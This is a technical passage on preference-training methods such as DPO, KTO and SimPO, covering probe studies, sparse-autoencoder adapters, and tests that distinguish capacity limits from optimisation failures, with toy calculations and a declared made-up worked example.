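| GRPO | 81.8% / 4.69 | 94.6% / 6.36 | 94.8% / 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% / 4.70 | 95.8% / 6.31 | 97.0% / 7.28 |

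DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read out on Llama and Qwen but not on SmolLM, while GRPO and KTO made them easier to read out on all three. To explain the differences, Sinha and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Using a variant that covers the original and trained models together, they concluded that DPO had rotated features that both models share, whereas ORPO had weakened them. But about 95% of the dictionary's features were inactive by the end of training, and the researchers did not test whether altering features would change the output.

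KTO's large gain may come from the data used to probe it. Sinha and colleagues probed each model on the version of UltraFeedback that matched its training method, and KTO's version labels responses one at a time instead of in pairs. KTO and SimPO used the same learning rate, batch size and adapter. The step size of Adam-type optimisers depends mainly on the learning rate, so KTO's adapter probably didn't move much further per step than SimPO's. Yet KTO raised probe accuracy by 8 to 16 points, while SimPO changed it by at most 0.2. Sinha and colleagues attribute the gain to KTO's extra penalty on undesirable responses, but their listed settings weight desirable and undesirable responses equally. The contrast between DPO and SimPO is harder to attribute to the data, because both trained on the same version.

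The MT-Bench scores did not follow the probe results. KTO had the highest probe accuracy on every model but scored slightly below the untrained model each time. On Llama, DPO and ORPO had similar probe accuracies, but DPO's score rose slightly while ORPO's fell sharply.

Probe results and model outputs need not agree, because a probe shows only that information is present in linear form, and that information affects the output only if the rest of the network uses it. Suppose the three-token model with "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" had a third hidden coordinate, equal to 1 after a good response and −1 after a bad one, and that every unembedding vector were zero in that coordinate. A probe could then recover the preference perfectly. Training that set the third coordinate to zero would reduce the probe to chance without changing any output probability. Conversely, training that moved only the first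 coordinate could change the answer without affecting the probe.

Sinha and colleagues also probed hidden states from stored responses. High probe accuracy means that the model's internal state reflects the quality of text that someone else supplied, but it doesn't show that the model can write good text. A fall in accuracy would still matter to developers who use such probes to monitor a model.

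### An adapter with readable edits

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built an adapter that can change a model only through the features of a sparse autoencoder, to see which features lower a preference loss. They placed it at layer 12 of two frozen Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO. At each token, the adapter uses the hidden state $x$ to strengthen or weaken some of the features, on average 95 of about 65,000 in the smaller model and 58 of about 16,000 in the larger one.

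Ferrao and colleagues argue that this adapter is expressive enough to replace ordinary fine-tuning. Near any given hidden state, it adds a linear correction $Ax + c$, where the rank of $A$ is at most the number of features it steers. A later weight matrix $W$ then acts like $W + WA$, which has the form of a LoRA update. Earlier work proved that LoRA can match any target model of the same architecture if the rank is high enough, and Ferrao and colleagues conclude that this guarantee also applies to their adapter.

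That conclusion doesn't follow, because the derivation shows only that each of the adapter's local edits has the form of a LoRA update. It doesn't show that the adapter can make every LoRA update, and it would also hold for an adapter that always added zero. As Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge, the LoRA theorem may also require changes in every layer, while their adapter acts on one.

The measurements are better evidence that the adapter can fit the loss. In the smaller model, the adapter lowered the SimPO loss from 6.99 to 2.58, while training all the weights lowered it to 2.19. In the larger model, the adapter lowered the loss from 6.09 to 2.46, below the 2.74 of a published, fully trained SimPO model.

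But the generated text became much worse. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76% to zero. When asked for actors who had started on Broadway, the smaller model ran words together and switched to other scripts. The adapter fitted the preference data about as well as full training did, so this is an extreme case of objective mismatch.

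### How much of the gain comes from style

Ferrao and colleagues then asked which features had lowered the loss. They used a language model to sort the features by their written descriptions. Features for punctuation, lists, headings and other formatting counted as style, and those for concepts such as honesty, ethics and harm counted as alignment. The researchers switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the loss again.

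| Changes switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

Turning off the style features removed 58% of the smaller model's improvement in the loss, while turning off the alignment features removed 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%, and more than half of the improvement remained with both categories off. Style therefore accounts for much of the improvement in the smaller model but less of it in the larger one. The classification of features is uncertain, because agreement with a human annotator was only moderate for three of the four sets of labels. Ferrao and colleagues calculated that, in the larger model, style features would still have three times the effect of alignment features, per feature, even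 if every wrongly included feature had no effect.

A difference in formatting could produce a large margin. Suppose both responses in a pair make the same points in eight lines, but the preferred one starts each line with a bullet and the dispreferred one starts each with an ordinary word. At each line start, the reference model gives the bullet a probability of 0.3 and the ordinary word 0.6. Training changes these to 0.7 and 0.2 and leaves the probabilities of all other tokens in the two responses unchanged. The log-probability of the preferred response rises by 6.8 nats and that of the dispreferred one falls by 8.8, so the margin is 15.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.191. The model now writes more bulleted lists, but their content is no more accurate or helpful.

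The same edit can lower the loss even if formatting does not match the preference in every pair. If the bulleted response is preferred in 80% of pairs and dispreferred in the rest, the edit gives an average loss of 0.50 and a reward accuracy of 80%. A model that had learned to recognise correct answers would produce the same figures if 80% of the labels were right.

A model can lower the loss without relying on style, however. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not use style features, the larger model still reached a loss of 2.62, close to the original 2.46, while the smaller model's loss stopped at 3.90. The larger model's win rate rose from 0.2% to 5.6%, and its GSM8K accuracy from zero to 19%. Both remained far below the original model's, so the style features caused only part of the damage.

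Ferrao and colleagues analysed only one adapter trained with SimPO, so their results do not show that DPO on all the weights relies on style to the same degree.

### Opposing components after DPO

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary DPO models by removing one component at a time. Their main test uses questions paired with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, where the preferred answer is the one in the passage. They set the output of one attention layer of Llama-3-8B to zero and measured how much the score difference between the preferred and competing answer tokens changed. If the difference shrinks, the layer normally supports the preferred answer, and if it grows, the layer opposes it.

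Before DPO, 283 of 300 questions had at least one layer that shifted the model toward the preferred answer by more than 0.5 nats and another that shifted it away by more than 0.5. After DPO, the layers' effects differed from their earlier values by 1.00 nat on average. The average effect of 8 of the 32 layers had changed sign, but 11 layers still shifted the model away from the preferred answer on average. On a larger set of such questions, 89% of a DPO model's outputs contained the preferred answer, compared with 59% for the model before DPO.

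This fits the finding about toxicity, although it concerns a different behaviour and a different part of the network. The preferred answer can win even while computations that favour its competitor remain active. However, the measurements are less direct than they appear, because later layers normally receive the output of the layer that Zhang and colleagues removed and may behave unusually without it. The effects measured for individual layers therefore do not add up to the model's total preference for an answer.

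Zhang and colleagues also used these measurements to choose where to add small trained corrections, totalling 256 to 16,384 parameters. On Reddit summaries, such corrections raised GPT-J-6B's win rate against human-written references from 44% to 62%, matching a published DPO model to the nearest percentage point.

### Small changes and limited expressiveness

The distance between a model's weights before and after preference training measures only how far that run moved them. The policy class includes every setting the run could have reached, so small weight changes do not show that preference training cannot change a model much.

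A small edit may be all that the loss requires. Take a model with 355 million parameters and suppose that each entry of the margin's gradient $g$ has a size of 0.01. To first order, changing every weight by 0.0000056 in the right direction raises the margin by

$$355{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.0000056 \approx 20 \text{ nats},$$

which lowers the DPO loss on that pair to 0.127 at $\beta = 0.1$. If a typical weight is about 0.1, each has changed by less than a hundredth of a percent. Fitting many pairs takes a larger edit, because their gradients point in different directions, but the number of parameters still keeps the change to each one small.

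The learning rate also limits how far the weights can move. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at the rate Sinha and colleagues used for DPO, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a run of 2,000 steps can move a trained weight by only about 0.001, whatever the model could represent. If the loss is still high at that point, the change may be small because training stopped too early. Yang, Sondej and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept their value vectors so close to the originals, but the DPO loss has no separate KL penalty.

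A model can have a severe capacity limit even when its parameters can change without bound. The earlier one-parameter model, for example, could never reliably answer "Yes".

The reported cosine similarities are also compatible with larger changes than they suggest. A vector that turns by 8 degrees still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original, even though its tip has moved by 14% of its length. Cosine similarity also does not show how many individual weights changed. Yang, Sondej and colleagues cite work in which pruning 3% of a model's parameters, selected for the purpose, undid its safety training. This suggests that the behaviour may depend on few weights, but training could have changed many more.

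A small edit can be enough to produce a behaviour or to remove it. Training had barely changed the weights of the model that Lee and colleagues studied, and when they reactivated a few vectors, the model produced toxic text again.

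## Controlled tests that separate a capacity limit from an optimisation failure

Two constructed models, one with a capacity limit and one with an optimisation failure, can have exactly the same loss and both have a gradient of zero.

### Same loss, same gradient, different diagnosis

The first model has one trainable parameter, $\theta$, and two preference pairs with margins of $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Its average loss is

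$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{-\beta\theta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+e^{\beta\theta})$$

As with the evenly split "Yes" and "No" pairs earlier, the loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where it is 0.693 and the slope is zero, so the model has a capacity limit.

The second model shows an optimisation failure. It reuses the earlier parameters $u$ and $v$, which start at zero with zero gradient. The margin of every preference pair is $uv$, so the loss is again 0.693, but setting $u = v = 5$ lowers it to 0.079 at $\beta = 0.1$.

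The second derivatives tell the models apart. In the first model, the second derivative at zero is $\beta^2/4 = 0.0025$, so the loss curves upwards. In the second, the table of second derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\beta/2 \\ -\beta/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The point is a saddle, where the loss has curvature $-0.05$ along the direction $u = v$ and $+0.05$ along $u = -v$. Moving both parameters by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by $0.05\,\varepsilon^2$.

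This table is too large to store for a model with billions of parameters, but a developer can estimate the curvature in one direction by computing the gradient before and after a tiny step in that direction. A test that takes less computation is to add a little noise to the parameters and resume training. From $u = v = 0.01$, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 920 steps to reach $u = v = 1$. Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 needs about 100, because it enlarges small gradients. A developer who stopped after 500 steps might therefore conclude that the model had reached a capacity limit when using gradient descent, but not when using Adam.

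Curvature cannot always distinguish a capacity limit from an optimisation failure. If the margin is a product of three parameters that all start at zero, the first and second derivatives of the loss are both zero there, even though setting each parameter to 3 lowers the loss to 0.065. Upward curvature in every direction proves only that no nearby setting is better. In the first model, it also proves that no setting anywhere is better, because the loss is convex.

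*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss is also convex if each response's log-ratio to the reference model can be adjusted independently. The only flat direction shifts all the log-ratios by the same amount. A saddle like the one at $u = v = 0$ must therefore come from how the network turns parameters into log-probabilities, not from the loss formula.

### Fitting one pair, then a small batch

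The simplest test is to train on one preference pair, with dropout off, and check whether its loss falls close to zero. The model with the capacity limit passes because setting $\theta = 60$ gives one pair a loss of 0.0025, although the other pair's loss rises to 6.0. The model that starts at the saddle fails, even though its policy class contains a solution. Failure on a single pair is therefore more often a sign of a training fault than of too few parameters. Such faults include swapped labels, a tiny learning rate and a start with zero gradient.

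Success shows that the code and gradients work for this pair and that some setting of the trainable parameters gives the pair a large margin. It does not show that the model's outputs have improved. In the one-prompt experiment by Razin and colleagues, the preferred token lost probability even though DPO trained only on that example.

The next step is to train on two pairs, then four, then eight, until some losses no longer approach zero. The first toy model fails at two pairs. When training can fit each pair alone but not both together, the labels are the first thing to check. Two raters may have judged the same responses in opposite ways, or the preferences may form a cycle that no score fits. Extra parameters would not fix either problem. If the labels are consistent, the remaining explanations are a capacity limit and poor optimisation.

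The number of pairs a model should be able to fit depends on which parameters developers train. A constant vector added to a last hidden state of 4,096 dimensions can give any desired margins to 4,096 single-token pairs if the differences between their unembedding vectors are linearly independent. A LoRA adapter with millions of parameters should fit a few dozen ordinary pairs, so if it doesn't, that usually points to a problem with the training settings. Fitting a few dozen pairs doesn't show that the adapter can fit 60,000, or that what it learns carries over to new prompts.

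### Finding a witness

A more direct test ignores the preference loss at first. Developers look for a witness, which is a setting of the same trainable parameters that makes the model behave as they want. They can use any method to find it. One is supervised training on examples of the behaviour. Another is to let the frozen model write answers with an added instruction $s$, such as "answer in two sentences", and train the adapter to produce the same answers without it:

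$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s, x)}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the resulting model gives short answers to new questions, a capacity limit cannot explain why preference training failed to shorten them. This holds only if the model trains the same layers as the failed run, keeps the same weights frozen, and uses a rank no higher than that run's. Success at rank 8 shows that rank 64 is also sufficient, but success at rank 64 does not show that rank 8 is. Getting short answers by prompting does not rule out a capacity limit, because the instruction changes the input and not the parameters.

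Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained small additions to Gemma models to work a given concept into every answer, using 72 pairs for each concept. They compared ordinary supervised training, BiPO and their own loss, RePS. BiPO, from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, is a DPO-like loss that trains a steering vector to favour one response when added and the other when subtracted. RePS drops the reference model, averages over tokens and gives more weight to steered responses that are unlikely under the original model. A language model scored the outputs from 0 to 2 on each of concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the table shows the combined score.

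| Trainable part | Model | BiPO | Supervised | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.149 | 0.710 | 0.798 |
| Constant vector | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.209 | 0.578 | 0.631 |

The supervised vectors have the same form as the BiPO vectors and score more than three times as high, so a vector's limited capacity does not explain BiPO's low scores. Each combination of loss and trainable part had its own search of 72 runs, which makes a badly chosen learning rate a less likely explanation.

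The remaining explanations are objective mismatch and optimisation failure. The experiment cannot distinguish them because Wu and colleagues compare steering scores, not preference losses. They suspect that BiPO's reference model discourages drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. The methods also differ in how strongly they apply the vector during training, and BiPO often samples a strength near zero.

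BiPO can work in larger models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes BiPO vectors for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers searched 16 candidate layers, found that middle layers worked best, and chose a vector at layer 31 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

DPO can also train adapters to steer strongly. Jafari and colleagues trained one set of attention adapters per model on pairs pooled from many concepts and tested it on concepts it had not seen. On the benchmark that Wu and colleagues used, the adapters scored 1.51 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.05 for prompting, and 1.52 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.24 for prompting. The scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. Jafari and colleagues gave their adapters the concept as part of the input, which made the task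 easier in one respect, whereas Wu and colleagues trained a separate addition for each concept.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express a given emotion. The intended emotion appeared in 87% of open-ended answers with few-shot prompting, 74% with supervised adapters and 58% with DPO adapters. If the adapters were identical, the supervised result would be evidence against a capacity limit in DPO, but the two runs also used different data, and the supervised run had 2,048 steps while the DPO run had 128.

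One vector in their comparison reached 92%, but its fluency rating fell from 5.0 out of 5 without steering to 2.4. Such a setting shows that the model can produce the wanted behaviour only if developers accept broken prose, so the definition of that behaviour should include everything the model must keep doing well.

### Comparing the losses and training on

Once a witness exists, developers can compute its preference loss on the training pairs, using the same reference model and $\beta$ as in the failed run.

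| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The witness has a lower loss than the trained model | Optimisation failure |
| The witness has an equal or higher loss | Objective mismatch |
| The search finds no witness | Possible capacity limit |

If the witness has a lower loss than the trained model, this proves that training missed a better setting, one that also has the wanted behaviour. If the witness has an equal or higher loss, this proves that the loss does not favour the wanted behaviour over what training found. The difference must be larger than the sampling error. For example, if the two models' losses differ by 0.02 on average, and the per-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across 2,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.011 and the result is uncertain. If the witness has a lower loss only on held-out pairs, the trained model has probably overfitted its training data.

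The last row is weaker because the search for a witness is a training run, which can fail. Suppose a rank-64 adapter learns the behaviour but a rank-8 adapter does not. Developers can compress the rank-64 solution to its best rank-8 approximation and continue training from there. If that also fails across several seeds and learning rates, a capacity limit becomes likely. Proving the limit requires an argument that covers every setting of the weights, such as the convexity argument for the first toy model.

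If the witness has a higher loss, another setting may still have both the behaviour and a lower loss. Developers can look for one by continuing preference training from the witness. They should keep the original reference model, because making the witness the new reference would reset every margin to zero. They should also train the failed model for the same number of extra steps, so that any difference between the two is not simply due to longer training.

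If the loss falls and the behaviour disappears, preference training is removing behaviour the developers want. If both continued runs reach the same loss but only the one from the witness has the behaviour, the loss does not distinguish between models with and without it, and the difference in outcome comes from the starting point. If the run from the witness keeps the behaviour and settles at a lower loss than the other can reach, the original run had an optimisation failure as well, even though the first comparison suggested a mismatch.

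### A least-squares test of first-order reach

Developers can also ask, before training, whether a small edit could produce the changes they want. They choose a set of responses and write down the wanted change in each log-probability as a vector $d$. A realistic choice is the difference that an added instruction makes:

$$d_i = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s, x_i) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

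Let $A_S$ contain the columns of the gradient matrix $A$ for these responses. Least squares then finds the edit $\delta$ whose predicted changes come closest to $d$, and the share of the wanted change that remains out of reach is

$$R = \min_\delta \frac{\lVert A_S^\top \delta - d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Take the earlier model with one parameter and three equally likely responses, whose log-probability gradients are $(1, -1, 0)$.

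| Wanted change | Closest first-order change | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, −0.75, 0) | 25% |
| (1, 1, −2) | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |

A small edit can make most of the change needed to favour the first response over the others, but it cannot favour the first two together over the third. A large edit can partly achieve the second change, since raising $\theta$ to 10 nearly eliminates the third response, though it also eliminates the second. At the saddle $u = v = 0$, every gradient is zero, so $R$ is 100% for any wanted change. A large $R$ therefore rules out only small edits, unless the quantities being changed are linear in the parameters, in which case it rules out all edits. For example, the log-probability gaps of single-token pairs are linear in a constant vector added at the last hidden state.

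A small $R$ can also be misleading. A LoRA adapter with 4 million parameters and 500 chosen responses will almost always give $R = 0$, because 500 gradients in a space that large are rarely linearly dependent. We then need to check the size of the edit. The shortest edit that gives $R = 0$ has squared length $d^\top K^{-1} d$, where $K = A_S^\top A_S$. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and we want to raise one log-probability by 5 nats and lower the other by 5. The edit has length 7 if the gradients are perpendicular and 71 if their cosine similarity is 0.99. An edit of length 71 may be too large for the linear prediction to be useful.

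Two checks make the result more informative. Developers can apply the edit, first at a tenth of its strength and then in full, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. They can also compute the edit from half of the prompts and see whether it predicts the wanted changes on the other half. If it does not, the adapter can alter 500 particular log-probabilities but may not be able to express the behaviour as a general rule. Storing 500 gradients of 4 million numbers each takes about 8 GB, which is manageable for adapters, but full fine-tuning would need far more memory.

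### Varying the rank of the adapter

A rank-64 adapter can reproduce any rank-8 adapter in the same layers by leaving the extra columns at zero, so the lowest attainable training loss cannot rise with rank. If the higher-rank run ends with a higher training loss, optimisation has failed. If only its loss on fresh pairs is higher, the model has overfitted. If capacity is the limit, results should improve with rank even after developers have tuned and finished every run.

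Most of the rank comparisons under DPO show little or no gain from a higher rank. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports DPO scores of 63.5%, 64.4% and 63.8% on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B at ranks 4, 16 and 64. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so these results are indistinguishable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), ranks 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results across four models, two values of $\beta$ and three seeds. The researchers did not have enough memory to run full fine-tuning.

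*LoRTA* (2024) found no steady trend with rank when training Llama-2-7B with DPO, and larger ranks did not help. It also introduced an adapter with about 4,000 parameters that reached a held-out DPO loss comparable to that of a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 524,000. At least on that dataset, an adapter can therefore lower the preference loss about as far with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

The exception is *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), which trained Mistral-7B to do one kind of task and refuse all others. On sentiment analysis, both task performance and refusal rates under DPO rose steadily with rank, and summarisation showed a slight trend in the same direction. This could be a capacity limit at low rank, or the low-rank adapters may have needed more steps, since the researchers tuned the learning rate, the number of steps and $\beta$ on one set of tasks and then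 kept them fixed.

Equal scores at ranks 4, 16 and 64 can mean that rank 4 was enough, or that the training settings prevented the higher-rank adapters from using their extra capacity. LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by a constant that is usually inversely proportional to rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites work showing that this also shrinks the gradients, so higher ranks bring no gain unless developers change the scaling.

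Other results come from supervised learning or reinforcement learning and apply to preference losses only by analogy:

- In supervised training, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a study of Llama-2-7B in which ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.
- *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, also with supervision. Ranks 8 and 64 completed the same final stage as full fine-tuning but took 1.56 and 1.13 times as many steps, with one seed each. A comparison after a fixed number of steps could have mistaken this delay for a capacity limit.
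- In reinforcement learning, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA performs comparably to full training even at minimal ranks. One proposed reason is that the updates carry little information.
- *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) trained a model on its own samples with guidance from a teacher. The average reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 as the rank rose from 8 to 128.

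*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used a Bradley–Terry loss, but to train a model that turns texts into vectors rather than generating text. The model's test accuracy rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64. The researchers attribute the fall to having too many free parameters for only 750 training examples. That is plausible, but we would need the training accuracy to tell overfitting from unstable training.

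### Varying the trained layers and the size of the model

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) held the number of trainable parameters fixed and varied which layers contained them. They trained attention adapters with DPO on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, using three seeds per arrangement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.692 with adapters in the first nine layers and lowest, at 0.675, with adapters in layers 13 to 21. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest loss was 0.656, with adapters in layers 6 to 16.

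These losses are barely below the starting value of 0.693. A loss of 0.675 at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to a uniform margin of less than half a nat. Each run lasted one pass through the data, about 625 steps, and probably stopped long before the adapters reached their limits. The experiment therefore shows where adapters lower the loss fastest, but it doesn't measure how far they could lower it with longer training.

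In a further comparison, which is close to a witness test, Chen, Dong and Zhang compared adapters in the middle third of the layers with lower-rank adapters that spread the same number of parameters over all layers. On Llama, the middle adapters had a lower loss by 0.0057 (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0109), but two language-model judges preferred the answers from the spread-out adapters, one of them by a net 7.6% of prompts. Rank-16 adapters in every layer could reproduce both arrangements, so this larger policy class contains one setting with lower loss and another with answers the judges preferred. This is a small case of objective mismatch, though the answers came from a single seed. On Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, a judge preferred the middle adapters.

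They also switched off parts of a trained adapter that covered every layer of Llama. Keeping only the middle third preserved 65% of the improvement in loss, more than keeping either of the other thirds. But switching off the middle third had no clear effect on the judged quality of the answers, while switching off the earliest third lowered it by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. The layers that contribute most to the improvement in loss can therefore differ from those that most affect answer quality.

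Model size is a poor way to vary capacity because larger models also start with better abilities. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* reports GSM8K scores after DPO of 64.4% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 88.1% for one with 70 billion, but much of that gap may have existed before DPO. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, results also improved broadly from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chen, Dong and Zhang measured gains over each starting model, and their middle-layer adapters added 0.20 points at 3 billion parameters, 0.15 at 7 billion and 0.43 at 14 billion. Freezing more or fewer layers of one model is a cleaner test of capacity because the starting abilities stay the same.

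### Learning rate and optimiser

A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning can be far too low for an adapter. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on biased data and measured how strongly training amplified the bias. Full fine-tuning at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ gave 0.96 and 0.99 on two measures. A rank-32 adapter matched these values at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times the rate, and exceeded the first at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Developers who used one rate for both methods could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the adapter lacked capacity. The test used one seed, and the paper recommends repeating it for every new model.

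The optimiser also affects what a change in $\beta$ does. The first gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first step of plain gradient descent ten times smaller. Adam rescales the gradient and largely cancels this effect, but $\beta$ still controls how long training keeps increasing a pair's margin. The gradient weight falls to half its initial value at a margin of 11 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, and at 110 nats when $\beta$ is 0.01. A test of $\beta$ with one optimiser may therefore not predict results with another.

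### Abrupt changes with beta and differences between seeds

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run used rank-8 adapters, the AdamW optimiser and 200 steps. He then measured whether each model gave right answers a higher log-probability per token than wrong ones on 14 short questions about logic, arithmetic, output format, false claims and negation.

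In Mistral-7B, the average margin on the three logic questions was positive only within a narrow band of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic margin | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Pollanen compares this to a phase transition. Between 0.008 and 0.009, the step-to-step fluctuation of the preference margin during training also dropped by 37%. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly over the same range, and the logic margin of Llama-2-7B stayed negative throughout.

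The evidence for a sharp band is weak, because the differences between neighbouring values of $\beta$ are about as large as those between random seeds. Five seeds at $\beta = 0.006$ had a variance of 0.016 on the logic questions (a standard deviation of 0.13), so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.18. That is close to the reversal of 0.22 between $\beta = 0.008$ and $0.009$. Pollanen's repeated runs at $\beta = 0.010$ also differed from the main run with the same settings. The main run had a logic margin of +0.04, but the five repeated seeds averaged +0.29. On resistance to false claims, the main run had +1.25 and the five seeds averaged −0.75.

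That sensitivity to the seed is the more useful finding, and he stresses it too. Runs that differ only in their seed have the same policy class. If one seed gives a good result and another a bad one, the good run shows that the class contains a good policy, so a capacity limit cannot explain the bad run. Comparing the two runs' preference losses then shows whether the bad run also failed to reach a lower loss.

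Another of Pollanen's experiments tests whether training first at a higher $\beta$ affects the final result. Five Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ had an average logic margin of +0.29. Five others, trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.02$ and then 200 more at 0.01, averaged −0.12. Pollanen concludes that training at a high $\beta$ does lasting damage. But the second group trained for twice as many steps, and the extra training alone could have lowered the margin. A run of 400 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ would separate the two explanations.

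For Llama-2-7B, he varied the learning rate over a factor of 20, and the logic margin stayed negative at all three values of $\beta$ he tried. Too small a step is therefore an unlikely cause, at least for the one seed he used. The result does not establish a capacity limit, because he did not look for a witness, and preference pairs may contain little that teaches logic.

Across the 13 Llama runs, the correlation between the final preference margin and the logic margin was −0.91. Choosing $\beta$ by the largest preference margin would therefore have picked models that did worse on the logic questions. But each run minimised a different loss, so the correlation does not show that lowering any one loss harms logic. Pollanen also notes that Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at $\beta = 0.02$ and describes its logic margin there as strongly negative, but his table gives −0.02.

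Accuracy seems to vary more smoothly with $\beta$ at larger values. *DiffCoT* (2026) varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 for Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B on two sets of maths problems, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of its value at 0.1. That range lies above the band Pollanen identified, so the two studies don't conflict.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers and outputs in this example are made up. Developers want a chat model to answer in at most two sentences. They have 2,000 pairs in which the short answer is preferred and the long one comes from another model. They train rank-8 adapters with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, copied from a full fine-tuning run.

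The table follows a typical pair, for the question of why the sky is blue. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every pair has the same log-probabilities, so this pair's loss is also the average loss. The last column gives the share of answers that are at most two sentences long, out of 200 sampled for new questions.

| Model | Short stored answer | Long stored answer | Loss | Short samples |
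|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −130 | 0.693 | 2% |
| First DPO run | −40.5 | −132.5 | 0.598 | 2% |
| Second DPO run, ten times the learning rate | −43 | −158 | 0.079 | 4% |
| Witness | −32 | −134 | 0.263 | 91% |
| Second run, continued | −46 | −173 | 0.024 | 5% |
| DPO from the witness | −34 | −161 | 0.024 | 88% |

After the first run, the model still takes four paragraphs to explain why the sky is blue, beginning "The sky looks blue because of a process called Rayleigh scattering." When the developers train on this pair alone at the original learning rate, its loss hardly moves. At ten times that rate, the log-probabilities become −38 and −188 and the loss falls to 0.0025, so the code and labels work. The model's own answer still has four paragraphs. A batch of 32 pairs also trains well at the higher rate, with the sky pair ending at −39 and −172 and a loss of 0.013, but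 the sampled answers remain long.

Repeating the full run at the higher rate lowers the loss to 0.079, but the model now opens with "Sunlight contains every colour of the rainbow" and again continues for four paragraphs. Training has made the stored long answer far less likely without affecting the long answers the model tends to write.

To check whether any setting of the adapter's weights can produce short answers, the developers ask the frozen model to answer in two sentences, then train the same rank-8 adapter to give those answers without the instruction. Asked why the sky is blue, the adapted model now replies, "Air scatters blue light more than red light, so blue reaches us from every part of the sky." It gives short answers to 91% of new questions, which rules out a capacity limit.

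The witness's loss of 0.263 is lower than the first run's 0.598, so the first run was an optimisation failure. It is higher than the second run's 0.079, which suggests objective mismatch in that run. The developers then continue DPO from both models for the same number of steps, with the original reference model. Both reach a loss of 0.024, but the model that started as the witness answers, "Blue light scatters off air more than other colours do," while the other still writes four paragraphs.

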